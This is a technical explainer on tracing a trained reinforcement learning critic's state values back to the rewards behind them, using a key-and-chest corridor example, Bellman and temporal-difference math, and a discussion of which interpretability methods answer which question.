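# Tracing a trained critic's state values back to the rewards behind them

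## What a critic learns and what its single number omits

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot, and receives a number called the reward after each action. Training changes the agent so that it collects more reward over time. Many standard methods also train a second function, the critic, which takes in the agent's current situation and outputs a single number estimating the reward still to come.

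The critic's single number doesn't identify the rewards behind it. An output of 0.81 could reflect one large reward a few steps away, several small ones, or gains partly offset by likely penalties. Researchers have tried several ways to recover this information after training. They map which parts of the input affect the number, edit the situation and record how the output changes, train extra predictors of future events, probe the network's hidden layers, or trace the number to the data that produced it.

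### States, returns and values

A state $S_t$ is the agent's situation at time step $t$, such as the position of every piece on a board or the picture on a screen. In each state the agent takes an action $A_t$. Its policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. The environment then gives the agent a reward $R_{t+1}$, often zero, and moves it to the next state $S_{t+1}$. An episode is a run from a starting state to an end.

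The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much less a reward counts the further it is in the future. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) trained a critic with $\gamma = 0.99$ on Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. At that setting, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one.

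The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from it on average, if it goes on following its current policy:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,\right]$$

The policy matters here. A treasure that the agent never walks towards adds nothing to the value of any state, however close it lies.

The rewards in this formula are the ones used in training, which may differ from the ones a player would count. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2019) describes the common practice of clipping rewards to a fixed range such as −1 to 1. With that range, the critic is trained on a reward of 1 whether the prize was 5 points or 500. Similarly, designers often use a discount factor to make learning easier, even when they care about the undiscounted total.

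Because the return from one step is the next reward plus the discounted return from the step after, values obey a recursive rule, the Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) \mid S_t = s\,\right]$$

### A corridor with a key and a chest

A corridor with three cells is enough to show what a critic's single number omits. The agent starts in A, picks up a key in K, and uses it to open a chest in C. The chest gives a reward of 1 as the agent leaves C, and the episode ends. All other rewards are 0. The policy always moves forward, and the discount factor is 0.9.

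We compute the values with the Bellman equation, working back from the end. Leaving C gives a reward of 1 and nothing afterwards, so $V(C) = 1$. Leaving K gives no reward and leads to a state with value 1, so $V(K) = 0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. Similarly, $V(A) = 0 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. The chest is the only reward source in the corridor, meaning the only place where the environment gives a nonzero reward.

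A critic has to arrive at these numbers from experience. Writing $\hat V$ for the critic's estimate, the temporal-difference update changes the estimate for a state as soon as the agent has left it:

$$\hat V(S_t) \leftarrow \hat V(S_t) + \alpha\left[\,R_{t+1} + \gamma \hat V(S_{t+1}) - \hat V(S_t)\,\right]$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves. The quantity in brackets is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the old estimate and a target. The target is the reward just received plus the critic's discounted estimate for the next state. Training one estimate towards another is called bootstrapping.

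Nothing in the corridor is random, so $\alpha$ can be 1, and each update then replaces the old estimate with its target. Starting from zeros, the critic needs three passes:

| After pass | A | K | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The value of the chest moves back one cell per pass. On the third pass, the update for A uses only two numbers from outside A, the reward for stepping from A to K, which is 0, and the number stored for K, which is 0.9, so the chest is not part of the calculation.

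Suppose a different corridor, in which picking up the key gives a reward of 0.9 as the agent leaves K and the chest is empty. The critic again learns a value of 0.9 for K, so the update for A is the same sum and again gives 0.81. Someone with the whole table could tell the two corridors apart by looking at C, which is worth 1 in the first and 0 in the second, but someone with only the value at A could not. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) call the value "a bottleneck on the information exposed" and prove that the expected future behind a value is not always recoverable after training.

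Removing bootstrapping solves only part of the problem. A critic can instead wait until the episode ends and train each state's value towards the return that actually followed. The update for A then doesn't use K's stored value. But A's target is still 0.81, a total that doesn't show the separate terms behind it, and the critic would learn the same value from a corridor that gave a reward of 0.81 at the first step.

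Most critics of any interest are neural networks, with no table to look at. Hessel and colleagues give the update for a critic with weights $\mathbf{w}$:

$$\Delta \mathbf{w} \propto \left(R_{t+1} + \gamma \hat V_{\mathbf{w}}(S_{t+1}) - \hat V_{\mathbf{w}}(S_t)\right)\nabla_{\mathbf{w}} \hat V_{\mathbf{w}}(S_t)$$

The error is the same as before, and the gradient $\nabla_{\mathbf{w}}$ spreads it over the weights according to how strongly each one affects the output for the current state. Since all states share those weights, an update for K also shifts the output for states that resemble K. For example, a cell with a key may get a high value in a corridor that the agent has never entered and that has no chest. So the network's value for a state can reflect rewards that followed similar states as well as rewards that lie ahead.

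### How the critic trains the actor

The actor, a network that outputs the policy, chooses the agent's actions. The critic distinguishes good actions from bad ones before the final outcome is known. It uses the advantage, which is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$, minus the value of $s$. A positive advantage means that the action has a higher expected return than the policy's average in that state.

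The temporal-difference error is a rough estimate of the advantage. In the trained corridor, walking forward from K gives an error of $0 + 0.9 \times 1 - 0.9 = 0$, so the step is exactly as good as expected. A stray step back from K to A gives $0 + 0.9 \times 0.81 - 0.9 = -0.171$, and training would make that step less likely. Neither step earns a reward, so the actor learns here from differences between the critic's values.

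A single error is only as good as the critic, so Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, proposed adding up the errors along the whole path, with fading weights:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the temporal-difference error at step $t$, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate relies on later rewards rather than on the critic's values. At $\lambda = 0$ the estimate uses one reward and the critic's value for the next state. At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate values cancel, leaving the actual return minus the critic's value for the starting state. On the first pass through the corridor, when every value is zero, the step out of A gets an advantage of 0 with $\lambda = 0$, about 0.52 with $\lambda = 0.8$ (the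 setting in the Crafter work) and 0.81 with $\lambda = 1$. Common implementations build the critic's training target from the same sum, so $\lambda$ also affects how much of A's value came through the critic's value for K and how much came directly from the chest.

The training method behind several of the critics that researchers have examined is proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced. It runs in a loop. The current actor plays for a fixed number of steps. The critic's estimates turn the recorded rewards into advantages. Then several rounds of gradient steps adjust the actor to raise this objective:

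$$L(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right]$$

The ratio $\rho_t$ is the probability of the recorded action under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, raising the probability of an action with a positive advantage no longer improves the objective once $\rho_t$ reaches 1.2, and lowering the probability of an action with a negative advantage no longer improves it once $\rho_t$ falls to 0.8. This clipping keeps any one batch of experience from changing the policy too much. In the same rounds, the critic trains on the squared error between its output and a target built from the collected rewards, $(\hat V(S_t) - V_t^{\text{targ}})^2$.

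The agent never looks up a value in this loop to decide what to do. The actor chooses every action, and the critic influences it only through the advantages. After training, an engineer could delete the critic's output without changing the agent's behavior. A critic's values are therefore indirect evidence of what its agent will do. The two learned from the same rewards, and the critic shaped the actor, but they can disagree. The evidence is somewhat more direct when the actor and critic share layers of one network, because the critic's error then shapes features that the actor also uses. PPO allows shared layers, though its original robotics tests kept the actor and critic separate.

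### When the learned number is wrong

$\hat V(s)$ is an estimate, and it can be inaccurate even when the agent performs well. The 2015 analysis of advantage estimation proved that with $\lambda = 1$, a bad critic makes the actor's training noisier but does not push it in a wrong direction on average.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, studied PPO critics for language models that learn to solve mathematics problems. The state is the problem plus the text written so far. The only reward is 1 for a correct final answer, and there is no discounting, so the true value is the probability that the model will get the answer right from that state. The researchers estimated this probability by having the model finish from the same point many times. In one response, the model went from a correct step to the false claim that an equation had only one solution. Its chance of success fell by 0.992,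 while the critic's output rose by 0.036.

Across many such intervals, the critic got the direction of change right 50.34 per cent of the time early in training and 45.91 per cent at the end. Random guessing would score 50. Many of the changes are small and hard to measure, which pulls any score towards 50, but leaving out the noisiest ones helped little. With the actor held fixed, a standard critic reached 51.19 per cent, and the redesigned critic that Wang and colleagues propose reached 53.94. A critic could fail this test and still give easy problems higher values than hard ones. But even a perfect explanation of such a critic's values would explain numbers that often have little to do with future reward.

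### Why recover the source

One reason to trace a critic's values back to the rewards behind them is debugging. The agent that Naderi and colleagues trained in Crafter earns a reward of 1 for each of 22 achievements, once per episode, and gains or loses 0.1 whenever its health rises or falls. It ended 69 per cent of its evaluation episodes by walking into lava. The critic's output was negative in about 72 per cent of the states just before. According to the researchers, few achievements remained to collect, hunger or thirst was about to reduce health, and death by lava carried no penalty. They added a penalty of 2 for dying, and the behaviour stopped. This fits their explanation, but a large enough penalty might have stopped the behaviour whatever the negative output stood for. Separate values for expected health losses and remaining achievements would have let them test the explanation directly.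 The researchers suggest that a single scalar may be too restrictive and that a structured vector might work better.

Another reason to trace a value back to its rewards is to predict what happens when the environment changes. Suppose someone empties the chest and training continues. With $\alpha = 1$, the critic still outputs 0.81 at A after the first and second passes, and its output drops to 0 only on the third. If training has already ended and nothing in the agent's input shows that the chest is empty, the output stays at 0.81. Psychologists call such a stored estimate a cached value. *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior* explains that caching takes little computation, but that learners relying on it do worse than learners that plan with a model of the environment when the environment changes quickly. Someone who knew that the 0.81 stood for the chest could predict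 immediately that emptying the chest would make the value obsolete and that repainting the corridor should not.

The last reason is that the number does not show whether an agent values something for itself or for what it leads to. In the corridor, the key is worth having only because of the chest. Animals sometimes come to value such things for themselves. *On the origin of the reward function* proposes that a neutral stimulus first gains cached value through its association with a reward, and that this value then enters the reward function the animal uses to make decisions. If something similar happened in an artificial agent, the key would keep its value after the link to the chest was gone, but the 0.9 at K would look the same as before. Naderi and colleagues argue that probing what agents value has become essential now that autonomous agents take part in cyberattacks. Their evidence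 comes from a survival game, though, and language-model agents may have no critic to probe. Methods such as GRPO and DAPO, which Wang and colleagues contrast with PPO, score each response against others to the same prompt and train no critic.

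## Four meanings of asking where a value comes from

"Where does the 0.81 at A come from?" could mean any of four questions. The input question is which parts of the agent's current view change the critic's output. The future question is which future rewards the 0.81 represents. The training question is which past rewards and steps produced it. The reward-function question is what rewards would make the critic's values correct.

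People often confuse these meanings. Yau and colleagues objected that most explanations of trained agents identify what in the current scene drives an action but omit what the action is expected to achieve. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, found similar confusion in work that divides credit among the features an agent observes. Much of that work did not make clear whether it was explaining what the agent does, how much reward the agent gets, or an estimate of that reward.

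### The four questions in the corridor

The input question needs a critic with something to look at. Suppose it is a network that sees the agent's own cell and the next one, so that from A the key is in view and the chest isn't. Suppose also that some training corridors had no key and never paid anything. To measure the effect of one part of the view, we replace that part, keep the rest, and compare the outputs:

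$$\Delta_i = \hat V(o) - \hat V(o_{i \to x})$$

Here $o$ is the observation and $o_{i \to x}$ is the same observation with part $i$ replaced by $x$. Replacing the key with bare floor changes the output from 0.81 to 0, so the key has an effect of 0.81. The effect depends on the replacement, since a key of another colour might leave the output unchanged. The value can't be traced to the chest in this sense, because the chest is not in the observation.

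Part of the agent's view can change the critic's output without carrying any reward or penalty. In Crafter, Naderi and colleagues swapped the agent's inventory between early and late moments of the game. The late-game inventory lowered the critic's output at both moments in 89.1 per cent of the pairs they tried, even though owning an item such as a pickaxe carries no penalty. They suggest that a full inventory indicates that the agent has already collected most of its once-only achievements.

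The input question also differs from the question of what the agent needs to see to do well. Beechey and colleagues show this with noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, where a perfect player always draws and the expected return is 0 from every position. In one position, the agent loses unless it blocks a line. The opponent's two marks on that line matter most to the result, because an agent that couldn't see them might fail to block. But no square affects an accurate estimate of the return, which is always 0. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), an earlier paper by the same researchers, concludes that dividing a value function's output among its inputs explains the function only as a predictor.

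For the future question, we write the value as a sum over everything that might happen:

$$V(s) = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \sum_{x} \Pr\nolimits_\pi(S_{t+k} = x \mid S_t = s)\; r(x)$$

The term $r(x)$ is the average reward for leaving state $x$ under the policy. An answer is the list of nonzero terms, with the place, delay, probability and amount of each reward. At A, the only entry is the chest, which is two steps ahead and certain to give its reward, so it contributes $0.9^2 \times 1 = 0.81$. The key is not on the list because leaving K gives no reward.

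Two lists of discounted rewards can differ greatly even when their totals are close. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, flying up has a value of 3.26 and flying down has a value of 3.52. The 3.26 comes from a single reward at the end of the path, while the 3.52 is the sum of 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81 from the four coins in order.

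The training question is how the critic would differ if training had skipped certain updates. For example, the critic that learned the corridor as a table received the chest's reward on each of its three passes, but only the first reward affected A's value. If the critic had skipped the update for that reward, A would still be at 0 after the third pass. Skipping the update for the second or third reward would have changed nothing, because C was already at 1. A's value also depends on the updates for the step from K to C on the second pass and the step from A to K on the third, which carried the value back.

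A fourth pass changes this answer. A now reaches 0.81 whichever single payment the critic skips, because another payment makes up for it, but A would be 0 if the critic skipped them all. So an answer to the training question sometimes has to name a group of events. It also has to specify what happens to the data that comes after the skipped update. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes keeping the later data as recorded from letting the altered learner collect new data, and gives an example in which the two effects have opposite signs. In the corridor the two effects agree because the policy never changes.

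The answer to the reward-function question is the implied reward, the reward function under which all of the critic's values would be exactly right. We compute it by taking each state's value and subtracting the discounted expected value of the next state. For the trained corridor, the implied reward is 0 for leaving A, 0 for leaving K and 1 for leaving C, the same as the real reward. But after only two passes, the critic's values for A, K and C were 0, 0.9 and 1, which would be exactly right only if leaving A gave a reward of −0.81. No step in the corridor has ever given a negative reward, so an implied reward can include rewards that never occurred. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) trains a separate reward network to match a quantity of this kind, computed from learned values.

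So the correct answers for A are a key in the present view, a reward that has not arrived yet, a few dated events in a training log, and a function that covers every state. Finding them also requires different evidence. A researcher can measure the effect of the key with the critic and one observation. Listing future rewards also requires knowledge of the policy and the environment, and the training question requires a record of training. The implied reward at A depends on the value of K, so it can't be calculated from the 0.81 alone.

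### Cases where the answers come apart

If someone empties the chest after training and the change can't be seen from A, the critic's output there stays at 0.81. The key still affects that output, the same payment on the first pass still produced it, and the implied reward, calculated with the old transitions, is still 1 at C. The question about future reward is harder because no reward lies ahead any more, yet "nothing" would be a poor account of what the 0.81 represents. The definition should therefore take the expectation over the environment in which the critic trained. Under that definition, the 0.81 represents a payment from the chest, even though the payment will not come. Whether it will come depends on the present corridor, and anyone can check by letting the agent walk to the end.

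Next, suppose a torch hung above every chest during training, and the network learned to respond to the torch alone. In C, removing the torch drops the output from 1 to 0, and removing the chest changes nothing. The answer to the input question is therefore the torch. The answer to the future question is still the chest, since torches give no reward, and rewards from chests also trained the critic. The implied reward is ambiguous, because "1 for leaving a cell with a torch" and "1 for leaving a cell with a chest" are the same function in the training corridors. They differ in a corridor with a torch and no chest, where the critic's output would be correct only if torches gave a reward.

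*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports a real case from CoinRun, a platform game that rewards only reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always beside a wall at the right-hand end of the level. The critic's output was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference to it. For this critic, "the coin" therefore correctly answers the future and training questions but not the input question.

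A critic can also be wrong about the environment it trained in. Yau and colleagues trained an agent to play blackjack from a small, fixed set of past experience. The agent overestimated the risk of going over 21 if it took another card, so it stopped too early. Simulating games from the same hand would show what tends to happen next, but not the exaggerated risk behind the agent's estimate.

For such a critic, the future question as defined above has no exact answer, because the true rewards don't add up to the critic's output. Repeated sampling from the same point shows how far off an estimate is, but not which mistaken expectation produced it. *Privy to the Foil* (2026) takes 256 samples per point for language-model critics. Yau and colleagues could see the exaggerated risk because they had kept a running record of expected future states while the agent learned.

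### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. For a critic's value, faithfulness has to cover training as well, so here a faithful explanation is one that accurately describes how the critic works or how it was trained.

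The explanation "The value at A is high because the agent is about to open the chest" sounds plausible in any corridor with a key and a chest. It is true of the original corridor but false of the one where the key gives the reward and the chest is empty.

Usefulness doesn't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a language model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, but they would learn nothing from them about how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation measures its plausibility and should not be used to test its faithfulness.

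Reinforcement learning researchers have often left plausible interpretations untested. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims that researchers had based on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a network. Only three came with further experimental evidence. One popular claim was that agents playing Breakout, a game about knocking out bricks with a ball, learn to aim at tunnels through the wall. One agent's map did highlight the area around a tunnel, but when Atrey and colleagues mirrored the bricks to move the tunnel to the other side, the highlighting did not follow it.

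People also can't tell when an explanation has misled them about an agent's reward. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for staying alive and one for dying quickly. They showed explanations to 100 people, who had to pick the agent's goal from the four, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

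| Explanation shown | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from training | 53.0% |
| Rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map for the next action | 22.5% |

How well people felt they understood an explanation did not correlate with how often they were right. With the saliency map, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals.

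The saliency maps could have produced these scores even if they were entirely faithful to what influenced the next action, because participants had to infer rewards from information about inputs. They could do that only if they already knew which parts of the screen an agent with each goal would respond to. The list of expected rewards had a similar limit, and worked well mainly for the agent that was trying to die, the only one with negative rewards.

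### What counts as an error

An explanation that is faithful for one question can be false for another, so each question needs its own test.

| Question | An answer is wrong if | Methods that address it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | replacing the named part, with the rest held fixed, leaves the output unchanged | gradient and perturbation maps, Shapley values, edits to the state |
| Future | the named reward is not among those the policy could expect in the training environment, or has the wrong size, delay or probability | belief maps, successor features, predictions of reward events, probes of hidden layers |
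| Training | training without all the named events gives the same value | tracing of training data |
| Reward function | the critic's values would not be exact under the named rewards | calculation of the implied reward |

An answer to the future question must do more than add up to the right total, because the corridor where the key gives a reward has the same total at A.

Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against grading explanations by what a model ought to have done, since a good method must be able to explain the model's mistakes. So for the input question, a method shouldn't be penalized for naming the torch if the critic does respond to it. But naming the torch is an error for the future and training questions, because the torch gives no reward and those questions depend on which object does in the environment.

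Edits to the state need particular care because researchers often use them to answer the future question. When Naderi and colleagues put a diamond in view and the critic's output rises only if the agent has the pickaxe to mine it, they have measured an effect of inputs. It takes a further inference to conclude that the output includes the reward for the diamond, because a critic that had learned only that the two items together tend to come before reward could give the same result.

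## When a value function determines its reward sources and when it does not

Someone who has a trained agent's values, its policy and the environment's transition probabilities can often work out exactly which future rewards are behind a value. Yau and colleagues wrote that they had "proved no post-hoc method could generate such explanations", where post-hoc means working from a trained agent without records kept during training. But their proof covers only methods that use the agent's values and nothing else.

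### The impossibility theorem

According to Theorem 1 of the paper, no post-hoc interpretation is possible in any environment with more than one optimal policy (a policy with the highest possible expected return), because the values are ambiguous. The proof is an example in which an agent starts in state $s_0$ and moves up to $s_1$ or down to $s_2$. From $s_1$, moving up gives a reward of 2 and moving down gives 1. From $s_2$, moving down gives 2 and moving up gives 1. The episode ends after this second move, and there is no discounting.

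The agent uses Q-learning, which estimates the action value $Q(s,a)$, the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing the best actions from then on. After training, moving up and moving down from $s_0$ both have an action value of 2, and the agent breaks the tie arbitrarily. $V(s_0)$ is 2 whichever route it takes, so we can't tell from $V(s_0)$ where the agent expects to go. Yau and colleagues found a tie of this kind in Taxi, a small grid game about collecting and delivering a passenger, where the agent's two best actions led to different but equally good routes.

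The argument depends on what counts as an explanation. "A reward of 2, two steps ahead" is correct for both routes. It is inadequate only because Yau and colleagues want to know which future states the agent expects. Answering the future question also requires identifying where each reward occurs.

The argument also requires a tie between optimal actions. If the best reward on the lower route were 1.5, an agent that always took its best action would go up, and anyone with a map could trace the value of 2 to $s_1$. The theorem's wording covers all ties, but some are not enough. For example, two buttons that open the same door give two optimal policies but only one sequence of future states.

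Finally, the argument assumes that the interpreter has neither the policy nor the transition probabilities. The policy alone would show which route the value comes from. If an actor always goes up from $s_0$, its value of 2 comes from the upper route, and if it chooses between the routes with equal probability, the value is an average over both. A Q-learning agent has no separate actor, but an engineer can read the rule its program uses to break ties, such as taking the first action in the list.

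The rule shows what the agent will do now, but it may not show which of two tied routes it used in an earlier update. That earlier route is part of the answer to the training question, and the belief maps that Yau and colleagues build up during training record it. Their theorem also rules out guessing an agent's plans from earlier agents with similar values, since those agents may have broken the tie the other way, but it doesn't rule out examining the agent's own policy.

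### Dividing a value among future states

Suppose we know the value of every state, the discount factor and the transition matrix $P$. The entry $P(s,x)$ is the probability that the agent, following its policy, goes from state $s$ to state $x$ in one step. We write the values as a column $V$ and the expected rewards for leaving each state as a column $r$. The Bellman equation for all states at once is then $V = r + \gamma P V$, and rearranging it gives the rewards:

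$$r = V - \gamma P V$$

Solving the same equation for the values gives

$$V = (I - \gamma P)^{-1} r = r + \gamma P r + \gamma^2 P^2 r + \dots$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, notes that the inverse always exists when $\gamma$ is below 1. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives the matching result for action values in more general state spaces. With no discounting, the inverse still exists if every episode is certain to end.

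The matrix $P^k$ holds the probabilities of being in each state after $k$ steps. So the entry of $(I - \gamma P)^{-1}$ for $s$ and $x$, which we call $N(s,x)$, is the expected number of visits to $x$ starting from $s$, with later visits counting for less. The value of $s$ is therefore a sum over future states:

$$V(s) = \sum_x N(s,x)\, r(x)$$

Each term $N(s,x)\,r(x)$ is the part of $V(s)$ that comes from rewards for leaving $x$. For the corridor with the key and the chest, with the states in the order A, K, C, the matrix is

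$$(I - \gamma P)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 & 0.81 \\ 0 & 1 & 0.9 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top row splits the value of A into three parts. If the only reward is 1 at the chest, the parts are 0, 0 and $0.81 \times 1$. If the only reward is 0.9 at the key, they are 0, $0.9 \times 0.9$ and 0. The parts add up to 0.81 in both cases.

| | A | K | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value when the chest gives 1 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
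| Value when the key gives 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0 |

As before, C is the only state whose value differs between the two corridors. The reward for leaving K is $0.9 - 0.9 \times 1 = 0$ in the corridor with the full chest and $0.9 - 0.9 \times 0 = 0.9$ in the other. In general, we can calculate the reward for leaving a state from its value and the values of the possible next states. To divide the value of A completely, we have to repeat this for every state the agent may reach from A.

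In the example from Yau and colleagues, the same calculation assigns the whole 2 to $s_1$ if the policy always goes up. If the policy chooses between the two routes with equal probability at $s_0$ and then takes the best action, the calculation assigns 1 to each route.

Large environments have too many states for a matrix, but a researcher with a simulator can run the agent for one step from the same state many times and average $V(s) - \gamma V(s')$, where $s'$ is the next state. Averaging is necessary because a single step can give the wrong reward when the next state is random. Suppose pulling a lever gives no reward and leads to C half the time and to an empty room with value 0 otherwise. The state with the lever has a value of $0.9 \times 0.5 \times 1 = 0.45$. A step to C gives $0.45 - 0.9 = -0.45$, and a step to the empty room gives 0.45. These average to 0, the true reward.

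Squaring the differences before averaging them gives 0.2025 here, which makes an exact critic look inaccurate. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* that squared errors from single steps always include an extra term for the randomness of the next state, and that more data does not remove it.

If the critic is exact and the rewards are known, a researcher could get the same list without the critic by running the agent forward and recording its rewards. The formula is more useful when the rewards are unknown or the critic may be wrong.

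### Equal values with different sources

Even a complete table of state values may not identify the source of the reward. Suppose the agent starts at a fork, F, with a red room on the left and a blue room on the right. Leaving either room gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.9.

| Policy at the fork | V(F) | V(red) | V(blue) | Part of V(F) from red | Part of V(F) from blue |
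|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Always right | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Left 70% of the time | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.27 |

All three policies have the same values and the same reward function, so no one could use the critic to tell them apart, even with complete knowledge of the environment and its rewards. Yau and colleagues are therefore right about the critic alone. But a PPO agent's actor supplies the missing action probabilities, so tracing the values back to their rewards requires keeping both the actor and the critic.

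The critic also has to be paired with the actor whose returns it learned. If training moved the policy from the red room to the blue room, an exact critic's values would be the same before and after. Pairing the critic with an old copy of the actor would then trace the value to the wrong room.

### What the values still hide

A full table of values and the policy together determine the expected reward for leaving each state. But this expected reward is an average over the policy's actions:

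$$r(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, r(s,a)$$

An action that the policy never takes has no weight in the average. Suppose K also has a button that gives a reward of 5 and ends the episode, but the agent never presses it. The value of K is still 0.9, so the 5 cannot be calculated from the values. The rewards of actions that the agent does take can also be hard to separate. If it takes two actions equally often and both lead to the same next state, rewards of 2 and 0 give the same value as rewards of 1 and 1.

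Action values remove this ambiguity, because subtracting the discounted expected value of the next state from $Q(s,a)$ gives the expected reward for that one action. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that exact action values always determine these expected rewards. A network's estimate for an action the agent never tried may not yield the correct reward, because it depends on what the network learned from other actions.

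Sources that give reward on the same step are also hard to separate, because the values contain only the sum. A reward of 1 for leaving C could come from the chest alone, or from a chest worth 3 and a trap worth $-2$. In Crafter, an achievement and a loss of health on the same step give $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$. Someone who knows the sizes of all possible rewards may be able to guess the combination.

A related problem arises when the reward depends on where a step leads. Suppose a step leads to a left or a right room with equal probability. A reward of 1 for either room has the same average as a reward of 2 for the left room and nothing for the right. Skalse and colleagues call a change that keeps this average fixed S′-redistribution. If the environment changed so that the step always led left, the expected reward would be 1 under the first reward function and 2 under the second.

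A much stronger result holds for changed environments. For any action whose transition probabilities have changed, and any expected reward we choose for it in the new environment, some reward function produces that expected reward and still fits the old action values exactly. The proof relies on rewards that depend on the next state. If rewards depend only on the current state and action, exact action values leave no such freedom.

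A value table also doesn't determine its training history. Suppose an engineer enters guessed values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1 in the critic's table before the agent has taken a step. Every temporal-difference error in the corridor is then 0, so training changes nothing. The finished table is identical to that of a critic that started from zeros and learned from the chest. The future question has the same answer for both critics, since both tables represent the chest's reward. The training question has different answers, because the critic with the guessed values would have the same table without any updates.

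### Implied rewards of an inaccurate critic

Real critics are only approximately right. If we put the critic's output $\hat V$ into the formula for the rewards, the result is the implied reward:

$$\hat r = \hat V - \gamma P \hat V$$

Let $e = \hat V - V$ be the critic's error in each state. Subtracting the true equation $r = V - \gamma P V$ gives the gap between the implied and true rewards:

$$\hat r - r = (I - \gamma P)\, e$$

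Multiplying both sides by the inverse matrix gives the error in terms of the gap:

$$e = (I - \gamma P)^{-1} (\hat r - r)$$

The same matrix that divides a value among future rewards also divides the critic's error among future reward gaps. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same relation for a fixed policy, with the value error equal to the expected discounted sum of the reward errors along the agent's path.

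For example, suppose the critic is right about A and C but outputs 1 for K instead of 0.9. The implied reward for leaving K is $1 - 0.9 \times 1 = 0.1$, and for leaving A it is $0.81 - 0.9 \times 1 = -0.09$. This one error produces an imaginary reward at K and an imaginary penalty at A, which cancel in the value of A because $-0.09 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0$. The 0.1 at K may only reflect the critic's inaccuracy there, but an analyst might take it as a sign that the critic has learned to assign value to the key itself.

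If the real rewards are available, the gap between them and the implied rewards is easy to measure. The average temporal-difference error in a state is $r + \gamma P \hat V - \hat V$, which equals $r - \hat r$. So if the critic's output exceeds its average one-step target, the implied reward is too high by the same amount.

Implied rewards are much more sensitive to errors in single states than to errors that all states share. With $\gamma = 0.99$, if a critic overestimates every state by 1 in a task that never ends, its implied rewards are too high by only 0.01 per step. But overestimating one state by 0.1 can make the implied reward there too high by 0.1, which is as large as the reward for regaining health in Crafter. So the critic has to be accurate about differences between neighbouring states. The language-model critics that Wang and colleagues tested got the direction of these differences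 right only about half the time, so their implied rewards would probably be mostly error.

The fact that the implied rewards add up to the critic's output is not evidence of anything. Batra proves that for any list of numbers, one per state, some reward function makes those numbers the optimal values. Even a network with random weights therefore has an implied reward function, and dividing its output among future states would give a meaningless explanation even though the total would be exactly right.

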